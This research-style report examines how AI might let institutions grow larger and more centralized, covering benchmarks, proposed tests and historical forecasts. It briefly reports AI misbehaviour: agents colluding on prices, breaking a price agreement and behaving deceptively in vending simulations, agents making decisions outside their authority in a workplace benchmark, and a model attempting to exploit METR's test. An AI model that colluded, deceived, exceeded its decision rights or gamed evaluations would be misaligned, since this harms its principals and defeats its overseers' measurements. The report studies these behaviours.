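The elasticity is roughly the percentage change in output per member when the organization grows by 1%. Without AI, it is ln(50/100) / ln(1,000/10), or about −0.15, so each doubling in size reduces output per member by about 10%. With easier coordination, each doubling reduces it by only about 2%.

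A benchmark that tested only the group of ten would rank the faster AI first, with a gain of 30% compared with 10% for the second AI. But in the larger organization, the second AI raises output by 90%, and only it changes the elasticity.

Researchers need to test group sizes that are far apart. If they overestimate output by 10% at one size, the elasticity is off by about 0.02 when they compare 10 members with 1,000, but by 0.14 when they compare 10 with 20. They also need several sizes in between, because output per member might rise before it falls. Since elasticity doesn't measure who is in charge, they should also record how many decisions the center makes or overrules.

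### Tests of a single worker

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known measure of progress in AI agents. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert takes to do tasks that the model would complete half the time. METR does not count work as long if people could easily divide it. For example, a thousand one-hour math problems count as a one-hour task repeated a thousand times. This makes sense for measuring one agent, but large organizations exist mainly to divide work and combine the results.

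*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's results. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Models did less well on judgment. When METR had them design new evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

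*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases in task length. The same could be true of an organization's size, so a model that helps a chain grow from ten branches to a hundred may not help it reach a thousand.

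Benchmarks can also overstate how well models do in real workplaces. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that, at 80% reliability, time horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its own internal work and 41 times as long as Google's.

Two recent tests also focus on individual workers. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people one of two Claude models for the same eight-hour programming job. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong tried six models on real tasks from the research organization Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee.

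### Shops and companies run by AI

Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI, have let Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The first version lost money. For the second, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), they used newer models and better software, and opened shops in New York and London. After these changes, few weeks ended in a loss.

The shopkeeping agent was also given an AI manager based on the same model. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the manager approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled refunds. Anthropic thinks the business may have started making money despite the manager, which shared many of the agent's blind spots. Both were ready to sign a contract fixing the future price of onions until an employee told them that American law forbids it. Requiring the agent to check prices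 and delivery times before making an offer helped much more than the manager did.

Project Vend is one of the few tests with real customers and several shops. But Anthropic changed the models, the software and the number of shops over the same months, and people still stocked the shelves and got the agents out of bad deals. The results therefore don't show how performance changes as one AI runs more shops.

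Tests with simulated businesses are easier to repeat. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes one, also by Andon Labs, in which an agent runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. In a competitive version, Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). The agents coordinated prices by email, but GPT-5.6 Sol soon sold below a minimum price it had proposed. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) calls Fable 5 a step back toward earlier Claude models that had behaved deceptively in the test. This would matter to an owner considering whether to staff many shops with copies of the model.

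*CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) had six agents run the farms, roasters and shops of a coffee supply chain for 90 simulated days. Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned the most, closely followed by GPT-6 Astra. Each agent tried to maximize its own firm's income, so the benchmark tests coordination through a market rather than under one owner.

Other researchers simulate the inside of a company. *CoworkerBench* (2026) tests one agent at a time on 100 tasks, with a total of 482 simulated colleagues who each have their own role and authority. Agents generally got the work done but often made decisions or promises that were not theirs to make. Most benchmarks don't test whether agents respect these decision rights. *MiniCorp* (Zeng, Dai and colleagues, 2026) simulates an online retailer staffed by agents that can return to a saved moment and try a different decision. Researchers could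 use the same feature to run one company twice, first with headquarters deciding and then with the branches deciding.

Most of these companies come in one size. *WorkWorlds* (2026) reports that some earlier ones contain only the systems and data their tasks need, without a history of past operations or employees' differing views. *AutoBuddy* (2026) has a generator that takes workforce size as an input. *AutoBuddy* scores an agent in one employee's workspace, but researchers could use a similar generator to create otherwise comparable companies of 10, 100 and 1,000 people.

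### Teams of different sizes

Some multi-agent tests do vary the number of agents. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, estimate how many independent opinions a team of N agents is worth:

effective team size = N / (1 + c(N − 1)N^(−β))

In this formula, c reflects how much the agents' answers overlap, and β reflects how quickly that overlap shrinks as the team grows. If β is 0, the effective size cannot exceed 1/c. On hard arithmetic problems, 30 copies of a small model had an effective size of about six independent agents when they revised their answers separately, and about 1.8 when they debated one another.

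Using results from teams of up to five, a formula predicted results for teams of up to 30 with an average error of at most 12%. A similar method for whole organizations would save a lot of money. But the formula measures how varied or independent the answers are, not how much work the team gets done, and a team that agrees on the right answer doesn't need varied answers.

Yadav and colleagues' information-sharing game comes closer to measuring work. When they doubled the number of copies from 10 to 20, what they call pipeline efficiency fell from 99.8% to 73.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 95.4% to 46.8% for o3-mini, apparently because copies struggled to answer requests and submit tasks in time. Those drops correspond to elasticities of about −0.45 and −1.0. Most models still completed more tasks in total with 20 copies. One doubling is too narrow a range to predict what would happen with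 1,000 copies.

The cost of running a team of AI agents can rise faster than the team grows. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that performance tended to rise and then fall as agents were added, while the number of tokens grew with the square of the team's size, so twice as many agents cost about four times as much.

How the team divides its work also matters. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* found that teams of up to five agents were a median of 1.36 times as fast as a single agent when tasks were preassigned, but only 0.88 times as fast when the teams divided the work themselves. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* presents a model that predicted the best team structure for 87% of new cases but explained only about 37% of the variation in performance. Researchers may therefore be able to tell which structure suits a job long before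 they can predict how well the team will perform.

### Tests with made-up records

Four further tests could measure the capabilities more directly. All use synthetic data, because real company records are private and expensive. Zeng and colleagues report that Google won a bankruptcy auction for Spirit Airlines' internal emails, messages and other records with a $10 million offer. Researchers also know the right answers in data they create, which matters because AI graders are unreliable. Without each task's checklist, four of the five models that *CoworkerBench* tried as graders missed more than half of the failed runs.

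Researchers would also have to watch for cheating. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the result depended heavily on how METR detected and counted the model's attempts to exploit the test. Researchers should therefore report the number of such attempts with each score, along with what the score would be if those attempts counted as failures.

#### How many branches one model can plan for

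Researchers generate a chain of shops that share trucks, a warehouse and spare staff, so each shop's orders affect the others. One model reads all the shops' reports and plans for the whole chain. As a baseline, a separate copy of the model plans for each shop, using that shop's records and messages from its neighbors. Both arrangements get the same total number of tokens. The score is the chain's profit as a percentage of the best plan that an optimization program can find with full information. The results might look like this:

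| Branches | One model plans for all | Each branch plans for itself |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 92% | 80% |
| 50 | 88% | 79% |
| 200 | 80% | 78% |
| 500 | 61% | 77% |

The test measures the size at which the branches start to do better, which here is between 200 and 500. This size is an estimate of the center's processing capacity. Repeating the test with fewer shared trucks would show how much the result depends on how closely the branches are connected.

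Experiments with robots suggest that such a limit exists. In *DynaHMRC* (2026), a central planner did worse as it had more robots to direct and more text to read. In one case, it misjudged the team's progress and left every robot idle. *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (2026) cites a study in which hybrid designs did better than both a central planner and a team without one. The shop test should therefore include hybrids. *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) does this by trying 15 combinations of central and local control with the same five agents.

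The simulated shops would send accurate reports unless researchers programmed them not to, so the test could greatly overstate how many real branches a center can handle. Researchers could rerun it with simulated managers who exaggerate demand to get more staff.

#### How much of an expert's judgment a model can recover

Volunteers each run a simulated café for several hundred mornings and get paid according to its profit. The records of what they do leave out some things they can see, such as people waiting at the door. A model then studies these records and runs a similar café for 100 new mornings.

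The baseline is the same model without the volunteers' records, since its training may already have covered a lot about cafés. Suppose the model earns $220 a day without the records and $276 with them, while the volunteers earn $300. The records have then closed $56 of the $80 gap between the model and the volunteers, or 70%. Profit is a better score than how often the model copies a volunteer, because it gives the model no credit for repeating a volunteer's mistakes.

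A good average could hide failures on unusual mornings, so researchers should report those separately. For example, a model that recovered 75% of the gap on 95 ordinary mornings could still average about 70% overall while earning less than the baseline on the other five. Even with separate reporting, someone who has played a game for a week has less tacit knowledge than a manager with 20 years' experience, and less reason to hide it.

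#### Matching files that disagree

For this test, a program invents a population and creates several agencies' files on it. It then misspells names, changes addresses, reverses dates and deletes some identity numbers. The model has to work out which records belong to the same person. The test compares its matches with those of standard record-linkage software, which gives more weight to a match on a rare surname than on a common one.

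The test measures the share of true matches each method finds while keeping at least 99.9% of its proposed matches correct. Accuracy per pair would be misleading because the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of people. Two files of 1,000 people each contain a million possible pairs, but two files of a million people each contain a trillion. A method that wrongly links one pair in a billion would probably make no mistakes with the small files and about 1,000 with the large ones. Researchers should run the test at several file sizes and with more agencies, each using a different format.

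Real errors often cluster in certain groups, but the program might spread them evenly across the population. Officials may spell a foreign name in several ways, and people who move a lot leave old addresses in many files. A model with excellent average accuracy could still regularly mix up members of one minority, so researchers need to put more errors in some groups' records than in others' and report results for each group.

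#### Catching planted fraud

The last test uses a synthetic company's ledger, invoices, delivery records and emails. Among a million transactions, researchers plant 200 frauds, such as payments for goods that never arrived. The model may wrongly flag at most one honest transaction in 10,000, or about 100 in total. If it catches 120 of the frauds within this limit, it scores 60%. Ordinary rule-based software is held to the same limit, and human auditors may investigate the same number of transactions.

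At a fixed false-alarm rate, a company ten times as large has ten times as many false alarms and needs ten times as many investigators. The researchers should therefore also run a version of the test that allows 100 false alarms at every company size. If a model still catches 60% of frauds in the larger company, the same audit office could oversee ten times as many transactions, although it would need more time to investigate the extra real frauds.

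Researchers can plant only the frauds they think of, while real thieves change their methods after others get caught. If one AI model writes the ledger, plants the frauds and looks for them, it may also find them by recognizing its own style rather than by detecting the crime. Different people or models should plant the frauds, and some should be able to change their methods in response to what the auditor has already caught.

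### What safety frameworks track

The leading AI companies publish frameworks that list the dangerous capabilities they test for. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025 has thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for automated AI research. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 covers the same weapons, cyberattacks, AI research and harmful manipulation, and begins to address models that might undermine human control.

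None of these versions has a threshold for how large an organization one center could control, or for mass surveillance. The companies revise their frameworks often, so later versions may differ.

The thresholds for AI research come closest to testing for these capabilities, but they mostly describe individual workers. Anthropic's first threshold is a model that could fully automate the job of an entry-level remote researcher. OpenAI's is a model that would help as much as giving each of its researchers a skilled engineer as an assistant. DeepMind asks whether AI could do the work of a whole research team, but not how the results change as the team grows.

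OpenAI's framework would make it hard to add central control as a tracked category. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and requires that the harm be sudden or impossible to remedy. A coup might qualify, but a government that gradually learned to audit all its officials and read all its citizens' messages probably would not. The framework has separate research categories for risks that do not meet these criteria, such as AI that can work independently for long periods. OpenAI could add capabilities that enable larger organizations there without first agreeing on a threshold.

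Contract terms like those in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon cover some of the same dangers. But they restrict what one customer may do, and don't measure how much a model would help a customer who ignored them.

### A benchmark that surveillance companies could use

A public test of these capabilities could also help people build them. If researchers ranked models by how well they match inconsistent files, a police force could use the ranking to choose a supplier. Developers often train their models to do well on benchmarks, and a program that generates fake files with correct answers would give them unlimited practice material. The fraud test could have the same effect, because software that finds hidden payments to a supplier might also find hidden donations to an opposition party.

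Using less sensitive data would help only a little. Researchers could have models match companies' parts catalogs instead of records on people, but a model that learns to recognize the same part under two descriptions may also get better at recognizing the same person under two spellings of their name.

Researchers could instead publish how a test works and how performance changes with size, but keep the generator, the test files and the most effective prompts private. They could also report matching accuracy in broad bands rather than as an exact ranking, and let vetted outsiders rerun the test. METR already keeps some of its tasks private. But then fewer people can find mistakes in the test, and the public has to trust whoever runs it. Researchers have less reason to keep the shop-planning test secret, because it can be useful without containing records on individuals.

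Withholding the generator would do little to stop a powerful government, which already has real files to practice on, but it would do more to slow small surveillance companies that have no such files.

Results from the fraud test could also help thieves by showing which frauds the models miss. Researchers could tell auditors first and publish the details once companies have had time to improve their checks, as security researchers often do with software flaws.

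## Forecasting larger and more centralized institutions

An AI model that can plan for 500 simulated shops may never run a real chain, because companies and governments decide for their own reasons how to use a new technology. People have tried to forecast those decisions since the early days of business computing, and many of their predictions about the size and central control of institutions were wrong.

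### Four forecasts old enough to score

In 1958 Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler argued in the *Harvard Business Review* that computers would centralize companies and leave them with fewer middle managers. Malone, Yates and Benjamin predicted in *Electronic Markets and Electronic Hierarchies* (1986) that information technology would shift business from firms to markets. In 1994 Erik Brynjolfsson and co-authors found that it had led to smaller firms (*Does Information Technology Lead to Smaller Firms?*). James Dale Davidson and William Rees-Mogg predicted in *The Sovereign Individual* (1997) that information technology would break up large states.

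| Forecast | Prediction | Score so far |
|---|---|---|
| Leavitt and Whisler, 1958 | Fewer middle managers, more central control | Wrong about managers for decades, mixed on control |
| Malone and colleagues, 1986–87 | More buying on markets, less work inside firms | Right into the early 1990s, wrong since |
| Brynjolfsson and co-authors, 1994 | Smaller firms after IT investment | Right about its own period, wrong as a guide to the next |
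| Davidson and Rees-Mogg, 1997 | Collapse of taxation and large states | Wrong |

### The managers who stayed

Leavitt, Whisler and the writers who followed them thought that middle managers mostly carried information between top managers and the people doing the work, and that computers could do this instead. Pinsonneault and Kraemer (1993), in *The Impact of Information Technology on Middle Managers*, compare the predicted company to an hourglass, because a few middle managers would rise to the top and most would move down to routine jobs.

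Drucker wrote in *From Middle Management to Knowledge Organization* that "very few predictions have been disproven so fast and so completely" as the forecasts that middle management would shrink. A twenty-year boom in middle management began just as people were making those forecasts. But according to Pinsonneault and Kraemer, Drucker himself forecast in 1988 that the United States would lose over 60% of its middle managers within a decade.

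Managers' share of American jobs instead rose by 4.2 percentage points over a period that includes that decade, according to *Change in employment share by major occupation between 1979 and 2012*, a chart from the Washington think tank EPI. The chart counts managers of every rank, and changes in job titles may explain part of the rise. Business Report's *Where did all the supervisors go?* says employers have renamed many supervisors "managers", often without changing their pay or duties.

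One explanation is that the technology was not ready. In *Implications of Changes in Information Technology for Corporate Strategy*, Scott Morton and Rockart (1983) found little evidence for the 1958 forecast after almost 25 years. They were not surprised, because companies had used computers first for accounting and then for orders and factory schedules. This let companies process the same paperwork faster but gave them little reason to reorganize.

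Pinsonneault and Kraemer give a different explanation, based on conflicting studies. Whisler found in a study of 19 insurance companies that computers had reduced the number of management levels and centralized decisions, as he had predicted. But a shoe manufacturer that computerized cut its clerical staff by 17% and increased its number of managers by more than 22%. Among 110 manufacturers in New Jersey, decisions tended to move down to the plants if the computer was in the plant, and up to the head office if the computer was there.

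Pinsonneault and Kraemer suggest that the effect of computers on the number of middle managers depends on who controls the computers and the company's other decisions. Top managers who control both tend to use computers to remove middle managers, while middle managers who control both tend to use them to add more. Pinsonneault and Kraemer fitted this idea to other people's published studies and had only one new case study to support it. If they are right, Leavitt and Whisler were wrong to predict one outcome for all companies.

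### Firms, markets and a reversal

Malone and colleagues started from the trade-off between buying something and making it in-house. An outside supplier can usually produce it more cheaply because it serves many buyers, but the buyer has to find the supplier, describe what it wants and guard against being cheated. If information technology makes all coordination cheaper, it should help markets most, because they need more coordination than in-house production does. The table shows this with made-up costs for one part of a machine.

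| | Make it inside | Buy it |
|---|---|---|
| Production | $100 | $90 |
| Coordination | $10 | $25 |
| Total at the start | $110 | $115 |
| Total if IT halves both coordination costs | $105 | $102.50 |
| Total if IT cuts coordination by 80% inside and 20% outside | $102 | $110 |

Malone and colleagues expected roughly the outcome in the fourth row. They pointed to airlines, where computerized reservations had raised the share of bookings made through travel agents from 35% to 70%. They made an exception for complex products customized for one buyer, which they expected firms to keep coordinating closely. However, from the 1990s, ERP and similar systems seem to have cut costs inside firms faster than outside them, as in the last row.

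The 1994 study had good evidence that IT investment was associated with smaller firms. It used industry-level data and four measures of firm size, and the decline in size was largest two to three years after the investment. But the study covered computers that predated the spread of enterprise resource planning (ERP) software. Brynjolfsson and colleagues later reported that average firm size in the United States had since risen significantly, particularly in finance, retail, wholesale and services.

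A forecaster who relies on studies of AI from the 2010s, before companies used agents, could make the same mistake. The direction could also change again. In 1986 Malone and colleagues imagined "automated buyers' agents" that would compare flights for a traveler. If AI agents greatly reduce the cost of finding suppliers and negotiating with them, the predicted shift to markets could happen forty years late.

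### States that were supposed to shrink

Davidson and Rees-Mogg thought that large organizations were losing the advantages of size, and that encryption would put wealth beyond the reach of tax collectors. They expected Canada, Belgium and Italy to break up. Rhodes (2021), in *The march of the sovereign individuals*, quotes their claim that by 2025 "it will be evident that you cannot make a superstate work". They predicted that by then China, the United States and the European Union would be close to collapse or have become voluntary associations.

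All three have lasted past the deadline. *Sovereign Nonsense* (Weyl, 2022) found that governments in rich countries still collected about the same share of national income as before. It also found that, since 2005, taxes and benefits had continued to reduce inequality by about as much in most of the 24 rich countries with data. Weyl strongly dislikes the book's politics, but anyone can check these figures. Rhodes credits the book with foreseeing a nationalist backlash, and Britain did leave the European Union.

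The book considered how technology would help rich people hide their wealth, but gave too little weight to how it would help governments monitor people. Employers report most people's wages to the state, so encrypting a bank balance does not hide that income. Rhodes adds that Davidson and Rees-Mogg did not fully separate what was likely from what they wanted. People who fear an AI-run dictatorship could make a similar mistake by treating the outcome they most want to prevent as the most likely one.

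### From capability to control

Forecasting whether a technology will increase central control requires estimating what it can do, whether institutions will adopt it and reorganize around it, and whether the center will then make or overrule more decisions.

Adoption can take decades, as it did with ERP. An institution can also adopt a technology in a way that defeats its purpose, as Soviet ministries did when they bought computers that could not share data.

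Companies can reverse reorganizations. In May 2026 Meta cut about 8,000 jobs, a tenth of its workforce, and a disproportionate share of them were management jobs. *Mark Zuckerberg's Meta bet that AI would shrink its management ranks* (Tronco, 2026) reports that by September the company was asking some employees in its new Applied AI division if they wanted to manage people again. The offer was voluntary and limited to one division, so it reversed only a small part of the cuts. But a forecaster who counted managers in June would have overestimated the lasting change.

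Companies also remove layers of management for reasons unrelated to AI. Citi, the American bank, went from 13 layers to eight as part of its chief executive's plan to simplify the company, according to Fortune (2026). A forecaster should estimate how many companies would have become flatter without AI before crediting AI with the rest.

Suppose someone wants to estimate the probability that AI will lead a particular retail chain to move decisions about prices and shifts from its stores to headquarters by the end of 2030. The probabilities in this table are illustrative, and each applies only if the answer to every question above it is yes.

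| Link | Question | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Can AI set prices and shifts as well as store managers do? | 80% |
| Adoption | Does the chain use it in most of its stores? | 60% |
| Reorganization | Does the chain remove its regional managers? | 50% |
| Control | Does headquarters make or overrule more of the stores' decisions? | 50% |

The chance that all four happen is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.12, or 12%. A forecast based only on the AI's abilities might have been 80%.

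Each later probability has to assume that the earlier links hold. Perhaps only 20% of all retail chains will remove their regional managers by 2030, but a chain that already lets AI set its prices is more likely to do so, so the table uses 50%. Using 20% instead would reduce the answer to about 5%. A forecaster who ignores the earlier links in this way can make almost anything look unlikely by splitting it into many steps.

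The chain could also centralize decisions while keeping its regional managers. The chance that it adopts the AI and keeps them is 24% (0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5). If headquarters takes over more decisions in a fifth of those cases, the total chance of centralization rises by about 5 percentage points, to 17%.

Raising each of the four probabilities by just ten points almost doubles the forecast, from 12% to 23%. Results from tests like the shop-planning test could help forecasters estimate the first probability, and surveys of companies could help with the second. Forecasters have much less evidence for the last two, so better evidence about reorganization and control would probably improve the forecast more than another benchmark would.

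### What to watch

Harter's *Span of Control* reports data from Gallup, a polling company, on how many people report to each American manager. The average rose from 10.9 in 2024 to 12.1 in 2025, and has grown by nearly 50% since 2013. But the median has stayed at five or six, because the 13% of managers who oversee 25 or more people pull up the average.

If the average span kept growing as fast as it did in 2025, it would reach 22 in about six years. At that span, the firm with 10,000 workers in the earlier example could remove a layer of management. At the average pace since 2013, reaching 22 would take about 18 years. Spans could also widen without supervision becoming easier. The typical manager spends 40% of her time on work other than managing, so AI could free her to direct more people by taking over some of that work.

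The table lists this indicator with five others, starting with those likely to change earliest.

| Indicator | Where to find it | Latest or baseline value | Known flaw | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal limits on joining records | Laws and court rulings | Rulings against the expanded SAVE and the IRS's address-sharing procedure, 2026 | Agencies can act before a court stops them | Leads |
| Purchases of data-joining systems | Government contracts | About $30 million for ICE's ImmigrationOS, 2025 | Price does not show use, and systems built in-house are missing | Leads |
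| Official decisions made without a person | Agencies' case records | Needs a first count, one type of decision at a time | Officials may approve cases without reading them | Moves with reorganization |
| Managers' spans | Gallup, as reported by Harter | Average of 12.1 in 2025 | A few very large teams raise the average | Moves with reorganization |
| Revenue per employee at the largest firms | Company accounts | At least $260,000 on average in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' sample, 2004–2013 | Rises when a firm outsources jobs | Lags |
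| Industry concentration | Census data | No single figure, but up sharply in finance, retail, wholesale and services, according to Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Hides local competition | Lags |

Laws and purchases are leading indicators because a government usually needs legal permission and software before it can search combined records. A purchase can still fail to produce results, as many Soviet purchases did. Market concentration is a lagging indicator because a company that has become easier to run still needs time to open branches and win customers from its rivals.

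Forecasters should be especially careful with revenue per employee. Suppose a company has $1 billion in revenue and 4,000 employees, or $250,000 each. If it moves 1,000 drivers and cleaners to a contractor, the figure rises to about $333,000, although the same people are doing the same work. Inflation also raises the figure, so forecasters should adjust for it and count contractors where they can.

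The share of official decisions made without a person can also be a misleading measure. An official who approves 600 of an AI's recommendations in an eight-hour day has, on average, 48 seconds for each, yet the agency could truthfully report that a person made every decision. A better measure would include how long officials spend on each case and how often they reject the AI's advice.

Surveys of executives' expectations could give an even earlier signal. *How is AI disrupting leadership roles?* (Tilo, 2026) reports on a survey of 775 leaders by The Conference Board, a business research group. In the survey, 38% expected AI to reduce the number of middle managers, but only 4% expected cuts among the most senior executives. That looks like a move toward the hourglass of 1958, but 30% favored spreading leadership across levels and roles, and 36% leaned toward a hybrid model that shares input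 and responsibility. Executives who expect fewer middle managers may therefore not expect to make more of the decisions themselves.

### Three questions for forecasters

Good forecasting questions have a deadline and a rule for deciding the answer, so that nobody can reinterpret them later. These three questions cover company size, government records and central control.

1. Will the largest American retailers gain market share faster than before? The Census Bureau surveys businesses for years ending in 2 and 7. The answer is yes if the four largest firms' share of all retail sales rises by more percentage points from 2022 to 2027 than it did from 2017 to 2022. The question is void if the Bureau has not published comparable figures by December 31, 2031.

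2. Will Congress authorize bulk checks of voter lists against Social Security records by December 31, 2028? The answer is yes if a bill becomes law by then that explicitly lets the Department of Homeland Security run such checks on citizens born in the United States. Executive orders, agreements between agencies and court rulings do not count.

3. Do plant managers have less autonomy where AI plans production? The answer is yes if researchers repeat the four autonomy questions that Bloom and colleagues asked, in a survey of at least 500 manufacturers, and find significantly less autonomy (at the 5% level) in plants that use AI for planning than in similar plants that do not. If several surveys qualify, the largest one counts. The question is void if nobody has published one by December 31, 2030.

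The retail question is about whether the largest retailers gain market share faster than before, because they were already gaining share long before modern AI. Mergers or a recession could still make the answer yes. Forecasters could add a second version that compares retail with industries that have adopted AI more slowly.

The question about plant managers comes closest to measuring control, but it is also the most likely to end up void, because it can't be resolved unless someone pays for the survey. Firms that already centralize decisions may be more likely to buy AI planning software, so a yes answer would not prove that AI caused the difference. Interviewing managers at the same plants before and after they adopt the software would provide better evidence.

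### What experts expect

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The study had three rounds in late 2025.

One of the risks was "power centralization", which the experts gave an average 18% chance of causing catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030 if companies and governments do nothing new about AI risks. Its average severity rating was 3.47 out of 5, just below the three top-rated risks at 3.49. Of the experts, 23.5% named it among their three greatest concerns, more than chose any other risk except weapons and cyberattacks.

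The experts also considered a scenario in which governments and companies make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from power centralization then fell to 11%, while their estimate for competition between AI developers fell from about 17% to 7%. One expert thought power centralization would persist because the organizations developing AI are often in the best position to benefit from it. But the study described the efforts only briefly, so the experts may have imagined quite different policies.

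The 95% confidence interval for the 18% runs from 12.1% to 24.8%. It shows how precisely the study measured the experts' average opinion, not whether that opinion is correct. Only experts in a given risk estimated its likelihood, so the 18% comes from only some of the 272 experts. Saeri and colleagues say the numbers summarize what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. They also note that participants in forecasting tournaments have given much lower probabilities of an AI catastrophe by 2030, between 0.01% and 0.35%, though one tournament used a threshold of 800 million deaths rather than one million.

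The study also defines power centralization much more broadly than central control of large institutions, as any AI-driven concentration of power and resources that leads to unfairly shared benefits and more inequality. The harm counts as catastrophic if it kills more than a million people, costs more than $100 billion or does comparable damage to something like democracy. But $100 billion is only about $12 per person worldwide, so an expert who expected a few AI companies to overcharge their customers could have given the same probability as one who expected a dictatorship.
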